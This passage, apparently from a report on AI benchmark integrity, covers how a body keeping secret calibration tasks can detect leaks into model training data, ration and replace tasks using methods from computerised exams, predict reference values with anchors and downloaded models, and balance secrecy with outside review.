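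The method did much worse on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. Results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate older texts from ones published in 2026. The method also depends on a feature that lets the user write the start of the model's reply, which some companies have withdrawn for newer models. Checking 100 texts can take 3,200 requests, which would expose a secret set heavily.

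Many methods also need more than 100 tasks. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) reports that its detector needs 50 to 100 tasks if it has the model's probabilities, about 200 to 500 if it has only right and wrong answers, and around 1,000 if the correct answers are unavailable.

### Single tasks that suddenly become easier

Organisations that reuse exam questions monitor how hard each one is compared with the rest. If many more candidates now get one question right but do no better on the others, that question may have leaked. This change in relative difficulty, called item drift, can also happen because schools have started teaching the topic or a newspaper has covered it.

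Exams have far more test-takers than AI evaluations. With 2,000 candidates, the share who solve a question has a standard error of about 1 point, so a rise from 40% to 50% stands out. With 12 models, the standard error is 14 points. An owner watching 100 tasks must also expect some to look suspicious by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the owner could flag a task with an expected success rate of 40% only if at least 11 of the 12 models solved it. Detection is even harder in practice because models, unlike independent candidates, tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. For example, a new training technique could make one type of task easier for all of them.

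Drift is more revealing when a model solves a task it should not be able to solve. OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not mention. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model had probably learned this from the software's public release notes, so solving a seemingly impossible task doesn't prove that the test itself leaked. A secret task written from scratch would have no release notes for a model to learn from.

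The owner can monitor drift without exposing anything, provided that it records the result for every task and doesn't publish these results.

### Re-running a frozen model

A change in the test set-up can also raise scores, sometimes by more than many leaks do, as ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra's memory settings.

The body can check for this with a downloaded model that came out before anyone wrote the tasks, like the one suggested earlier for testing evaluators. If the model scored 50 last year and scores 58 now, something in the set-up must have changed, such as a time limit, a software package or the grader. If it still scores 50 while a new closed model does unexpectedly well, the cause is more likely to be the new model. On the assumptions used earlier, two averages of ten runs should differ by no more than about 3.6 points by chance. The runs are offline, so the body can repeat them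 as often as it likes.

A frozen model's scores can't reveal a leak by themselves, and they don't reflect every change in the set-up. For example, better memory settings may greatly help a new model but not an old one that can't use them. A frozen model with web access also isn't completely frozen, because the pages it finds can change.

A frozen model is particularly useful together with a parallel set of reserve tasks. Suppose the frozen model scores 50 on the secret tasks and 44 on the reserve tasks, and a new closed model scores 70 and 63. The frozen model can't have seen either set, so its 6-point gap probably means the reserve tasks are harder. That would explain most of the new model's 7-point gap, which would look suspicious by itself.

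### A small set and a closed model

For 100 tasks and a model behind an API, the most useful preparations are a private marker on each task, a randomly chosen reserve and a frozen model to check the set-up. The body must arrange the first two before it sends out any tasks. Together they have a good chance of revealing a leak of the whole set that has substantially raised a model's score, but they will usually miss a leak of ten tasks. The public-secret gap and drift in single tasks are worth watching because this requires nothing extra, but neither is conclusive. Persistent questioning and the statistical detectors expose the tasks too much for what they reveal about a closed model.

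A check that finds nothing should therefore change the body's opinion very little. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that ten tasks have leaked and raised a model's score by 6 points. It compares two sets of 100 tasks and sees no significant rise. The comparison would miss such a leak about 86% of the time, so the body's estimate should fall only to 18%. With about 1,060 tasks in each set, the same result would bring it down to 5%. This is why Shihab and colleagues argue that a negative result is informative only if the auditor also reports how large a leak the check could have found. Outsiders usually can't work this out for closed models because they lack matching examples of text the model has and has not seen.

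A clean result is weaker still because all of these methods examine the models available today, while a developer may have a copy of the tasks in a log that it won't train on until next year. Angulo and colleagues propose a form for reporting contamination along with each score. The form allows "unknown" as an entry, which will often be the accurate one for a secret set that has been sent through a closed API.

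## When should secret tasks be replaced?

The owner of a secret set can retire its tasks after a fixed time, after a fixed number of exposures, or when a leak seems likely from the scores. For a small set, an exposure limit is the best routine rule, because leaks often show up in scores late or not at all. A time limit is a useful backup, and the owner should retire tasks before either limit if there is clear evidence of a leak.

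### Time, exposures and changes in score

A time limit is easy to plan and budget for. It also covers risks that don't depend on how often the tasks are used. Models improve, employees with access to the tasks leave, and a developer may train on an old log at any time. But a time limit puts a set that was sent out twice in a year on the same replacement schedule as one that was sent out sixty times.

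An exposure limit is based on how often a task is used, but the number of exposures is only a rough guide to the risk. In *Defining Item Compromise*, a paper on high-stakes exams, Zara (2006) points out that showing a question once to the wrong candidate can compromise it, while another question may stay safe after hundreds of thousands of candidates have seen it. Zara therefore calls a question compromised only if its difficulty has changed and there is good reason to attribute the change to leaked content or overuse.

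That standard suits an exam with thousands of candidates per question. With only 100 tasks, a body would usually miss a small leak, and would often keep using leaked tasks while it waited for evidence. Detection works better as an emergency rule. For example, if a model reproduces a private marker, the body should immediately retire every task that carried it.

Zara also distinguishes a compromised question from a compromised test, in which leaked questions distort the scores. One leaked task can change a score on 100 tasks by at most 1 point, and the body can replace that task. If the whole set has leaked, the body needs 100 new tasks at once, so it should keep a spare set ready.

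### What replacement costs

An exposure limit determines how many tasks the body has to write:

new tasks per year = sessions per year × tasks per session / exposures allowed per task

Suppose three evaluators each test two models in four rounds a year, using 100 tasks each time. That makes 24 sessions. If the body replaces each task after six exposures, it needs 24 × 100 / 6 = 400 new tasks a year. If each task takes a skilled person one day to write and check, the work amounts to nearly two full-time jobs.

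The table shows other limits. The last column uses the earlier illustrative assumption that each session has a 2% chance that a developer keeps a copy.

| Exposures allowed | New tasks per year | Working life of a 100-task set | Chance that no developer has kept a copy by retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 2 weeks | 98% |
| 3 | 800 | 6–7 weeks | 94% |
| 6 | 400 | 3 months | 89% |
| 12 | 200 | 6 months | 78% |
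| 24 | 100 | 1 year | 62% |

The formula counts a session as one exposure, though each session shows the tasks to both an evaluator and a developer. If the body counts these as two exposures, a limit of six allows only three sessions, and the number of tasks needed doubles to 800.

Halving the number of tasks per session halves the cost but makes the standard error about 40% larger. Having evaluators run a downloaded model offline is a better way to reduce the cost, because the body can reasonably allow more of these sessions if it trusts the evaluators.

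### How computerised exams ration their questions

Many computerised exams run all year and draw on a bank of reusable questions. In an adaptive exam, a program chooses each question based on the candidate's answers so far. It tends to pick the questions that reveal the most about the candidate's ability, so without limits it would use a few questions constantly and many others hardly at all.

The most popular remedy is a method that Sympson and Hetter published in 1985, according to Barrada, Veldkamp and Olea (2009), in *Multiple Maximum Exposure Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*. It works like this:

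1. The exam's owner sets a maximum exposure rate, such as 20% of candidates.
2. It simulates thousands of candidates and counts how often the program selects each question.
3. If the program selects a question for 50% of them, the owner gives that question a pass probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A question that the program selects for fewer than 20% keeps a probability of 1.
4. The owner repeats the simulation and adjusts the probabilities, because holding back one favourite makes others more popular. It stops when all the rates are close to the limit or below it.
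5. In the real exam, the program draws a random number each time it selects a question. It shows the popular question with probability 0.4 and otherwise moves on to the next-best one.

The simulations take a long time. A newer method avoids them by adjusting the probabilities after each real candidate. If the limit is 25% and half the candidates so far have received a question, the program makes that question available to only about half of the next candidates.

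The maximum exposure rate cannot be lower than the test length divided by the bank size. Barrada and colleagues simulated 25-question tests from banks of 500, so the lowest possible limit was 5%. Stricter limits also reduce precision, because the program has to use less informative questions.

These methods protect the most frequently chosen questions but can leave others unused. *Constructing rotating item pools for constrained adaptive testing* (2004) describes a possible solution to both problems. The owner divides its question bank into smaller pools, which may overlap but have similar content and difficulty, and rotates them among testing sites. Many adaptive exams now rotate pools, according to *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions* (Wang and colleagues, 2022). But keeping the pools completely separate is expensive. Zara knew of no exam that changed its pool daily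 without reusing many of the same questions.

Zara also suggests logging every question a candidate has received and switching those questions off if the candidate returns. This approach suits AI tests well. The body could keep a similar log for each developer and evaluator, and repeat tasks only when it has no alternative.

An organization that gives every model the same 100 tasks doesn't need Sympson and Hetter's method. It would need something similar if it picked tasks for each model, because it would keep choosing the few tasks that the best models solve about half the time.

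### How quickly exam questions become known

Published reports range from leaks within days to no visible leak. Smith (2014), in *The Susceptibility of Performance Items to Exposure*, reports that questions from IT certification exams, and sometimes whole question banks, are often online within days. The adaptive version of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, also had leaks after its launch in November 1993. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* recounts that the coaching company Kaplan compiled a list of the test's questions to show its owner, ETS, how easy they were to obtain. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, but its account also quotes ETS test developers who had warned a year before the launch that candidates might memorise parts of the question pool and combine them.

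Other exams seem to have leaked very little. *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* looked for correct answers that came suspiciously fast. In one exam, 2 of 111 questions and 2 of 1,172 candidates looked suspicious, and an adaptive exam showed no sign of leaks. *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years* (Gorham, 2005) describes an exam that still used some questions with difficulty estimates from ten years earlier, though nobody had checked whether those estimates still held.

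Candidates who see the same question twice gain little from the repetition. In *The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items*, a study of a medical certification exam, people retaking the test went from wrong to right on about 15% of repeated questions and from right to wrong on about 11%. On average, they did better on repeated questions than on new ones by 0.029 logits, which is less than 1 percentage point for a question that half of them answer correctly.

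When to replace a task also depends on its type. Smith compared multiple-choice questions with practical tasks, such as configuring a simulated computer, in seven IT exams. Multiple-choice questions became relatively easier in all seven, while practical tasks became relatively harder in every exam that included them. This is partly arithmetic, because when one type becomes relatively easier, another has to become relatively harder. In raw scores, multiple-choice questions became easier in five exams and stayed about the same in two. Practical tasks became easier in only two exams, and more slowly than the multiple-choice questions. Smith suggests that knowing a practical task in advance helps less because the candidate still has to carry it out.

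### Why an API log changes the rules

That protection is much weaker for AI models. A person who has heard about a programming task still has to write the program, but a model that trained on a log containing a correct solution may be able to reproduce that solution.

A log also records all 100 tasks word for word, while an exam candidate remembers only a few questions. Unlike most exam candidates, the same developer then comes back for the next session.

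For this reason, the body shouldn't spread use evenly over the whole bank, as the exams do. Suppose it has 400 tasks for the year and draws 100 at random for each of the 24 sessions. Each task is used six times on average, as in the cost formula, but about 330 of the 400 have already been used after six sessions. If the body instead uses the same 100 tasks for those six sessions, the other 300 are still unseen. If there is a leak in April, it can then switch to a fresh set.

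### Replacement schedules in use

ARC Prize relies on new versions of its test, which it aims to release roughly once a year. This schedule is recent, as the first version dates from 2019, the second from March 2025 and the third from March 2026. GPT-6 Astra almost fully solved the third version with the adapted set-up about six months after its release, so even a year was too long. New versions give strong models something new to solve, but they differ in difficulty and the third has a new format, so they aren't the matched sets that a calibration programme needs.

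*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using each set of tasks for only one round. Every six months, their system, ArxivRoll, automatically turns recent papers from the preprint server arXiv into a new test. Models put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or pick the passage that comes next. After the round, the team publishes the test and marks it as expired.

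Generating tasks automatically makes them much easier to replace and can produce tests of consistent difficulty. Liang and colleagues generated the computer science part of their 2024b edition 32 times from the same papers, and the scores of one model, Llama 3 8B, had a standard deviation of less than 1 point. A test made from the next half-year's papers may still differ in difficulty. The method also suits only tasks that a program can write and grade, such as sorting sentences, which is a poor substitute for 100 carefully designed programming tasks.

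LiveBench, a public test, relies on new questions instead of secrecy. According to *EnigmaForge* (2026), LiveBench publishes new questions every month from sources newer than the models' training data. *EnigmaForge* itself describes a program that generates new puzzles on demand and proves that each has a unique solution, so nothing has to stay secret.

AILuminate, the safety test by MLCommons, replaces prompts within a large hidden set. Its first version had 12,000 hidden prompts and 12,000 practice prompts, drawn at random from the same collection (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the hidden set and monitor for signs of overfitting. In April 2026 it announced a new system for managing its prompts, including how it decides when to refresh them. This work includes measuring the quality of each new prompt and finding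 enough contributors to keep up the pace (MLCommons, *Continuous prompt stewardship*, 2026).

A large task set is easier to replace gradually. If MLCommons replaces 1,200 of its 12,000 prompts with ones on which scores are 10 points lower, the overall score falls by only 1 point. If an organization with 100 tasks replaces all of them with tasks that are harder by the same amount, its overall score falls by the full 10 points.

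The photos in NIST's face recognition tests need replacing much less often, because developers never receive them. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) warn in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* that if NIST catches software trying to contact a server, it will stop all tests for that organisation and delete its reports.

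The scores can still leak information, so NIST accepts only one submission per developer every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow tuning to the test data and save computing time. At this rate, a developer receives about 30 scores in ten years. The limit was still in force when NIST last updated *Face Technology Evaluations* in April 2025, and Biometric Update's *Biometric testing* lists a new report from September 2026.

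Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST* reports that NIST would like to build new sets of selfies and driver's licence scans but lacks access to suitable images. The calibration body has an advantage because it can write new programming tasks whenever it has the money.

### Finding a reference value without exposing the task

A new calibration task has no reference value until somebody has tried it on a model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the trial exposes the task to the developer.

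Exam makers try out new questions by mixing them into real tests without counting the answers. All seven exams that Smith studied did this. The body could do the same, but each trial would use up one of a task's six exposures. That would leave only five for actual checks, so the body would need 480 new tasks a year instead of 400.

Offline trials on a downloaded model avoid this. If the body will check the evaluators on that same model, it can use the model's average score over several runs as the reference value.

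When the check has to use a closed model, the body can predict the reference value from offline trials. Suppose it keeps 20 of its 100 old tasks as anchors, which are tasks that appear in both the old and the new version, and replaces the other 80. It already has these results:

| | 80 old tasks | 80 new tasks | 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Closed model | 68% | not yet tried | 70% |

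The new tasks are harder for the downloaded model. Its odds of solving a task fall from 0.50/0.50 = 1 to 0.44/0.56 = 0.79. If the closed model's odds fall by the same factor, they become

(0.68/0.32) × 0.79 ≈ 1.67

which corresponds to a score of 1.67/2.67, or about 62.5%. With the anchors, the predicted reference value for the new version is 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 70 = 64%.

Subtracting 6 points from 68 would have given almost the same result, but odds work better near the ends of the scale. For a model that solves 97% of the old tasks, subtraction predicts 91%, while odds predict about 96%.

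The prediction could still be wrong, because a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another. The body should therefore test several downloaded models on the tasks. If one model scores 6 points lower on the new tasks than on the old ones and another scores 10 points higher, no single adjustment will be reliable.

The anchors help distinguish a bad prediction from a faulty evaluator set-up. Suppose three evaluators all score about 70% on the anchors but only 55% on the new tasks. They can evidently run the closed model correctly, so the prediction of 62.5% was probably too high. If only one evaluator falls short, with 58% on the anchors and 50% on the new tasks, its set-up probably has a fault. Twenty anchors can reveal only large errors, though, because the difference between the body's and the evaluator's anchor scores has a standard error of about 4 points even if each averages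 ten runs.

Anchors stay in use longer than other tasks, so they are more likely to leak. The body should choose anchors with few exposures and replace them in the next version. Hess, Zhu and colleagues (2011) studied ten forms of a medical exam and call finding problematic anchors a critical step in linking tests. They looked for changes in difficulty, answers that didn't fit the statistical model, and unusual response times.

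If each version shares anchors only with the one before it, small errors add up. If the errors are independent and each link has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error after five links is about 4.5 points. The body can avoid this with a downloaded model, which it can run on every version, including the first.

MLCommons uses a similar comparison in its grades. Ghosh and colleagues divide a system's rate of unsafe answers by that of a reference system based on the two safest models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If a system has 3% unsafe answers and the reference has 2%, the ratio is 1.5. If harder prompts raise the rates to 4.5% and 3%, the ratio stays the same. But MLCommons expects the reference to improve as better open models appear, so a system will have to be safer to earn the same grade in later years. A body that wants to compare results over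 time should keep the old reference model as well.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can't check secret tasks for wrong answers or bias. To address this, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content is the questions, the answers, and the rules for grading answers and totalling scores. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

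Truong and colleagues use the SAT, a US college admissions test, as their example. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups. They also acknowledge opposing views. Some people want to make everything public and constantly add to the test to keep ahead of contamination, while others think only full secrecy can protect a test from models that memorise so much.

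For calibration, the body should make one change to the compromise and publish its grading rules. Truong and colleagues count these as private content, partly because Chatbot Arena's public scoring formula gave developers something to optimise for, but evaluators can't reproduce a reference value without knowing how to grade the answers. The body should also publish the types of task, the method for measuring reference values and the tolerance for passing.

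Publishing retired tasks lets outsiders find wrong answers that a public design doesn't reveal. With six exposures per task and 24 sessions a year, they could inspect a set about three months after its first use. If the body published a hash of the set before using it, outsiders could also confirm that the published tasks were the ones used. When someone finds a wrong answer, the body can correct the affected results and look for the same mistake in its current set.

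Developers can train on published retired tasks and become better at similar ones, so the body has to hold back its anchors and any task that closely resembles one still in use. Publication also removes one way to discover old leaks. If a model recites an unpublished task two years later, the task must have leaked, but if it recites a published one, it may have read the published copy. The body could publish a random half of each retired set and keep the rest secret to detect leaks. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate of the whole set from the published half.

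Some tasks are too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about weapons. Truong and colleagues note that NIST often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation has ended. Independent experts can still inspect secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods and data security, though not every result.

An owner could use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that it graded every model against the same hidden answers. *EnigmaForge* mentions P⁴Bench, which uses such proofs. Someone still has to read the tasks to find out whether the answers are right.
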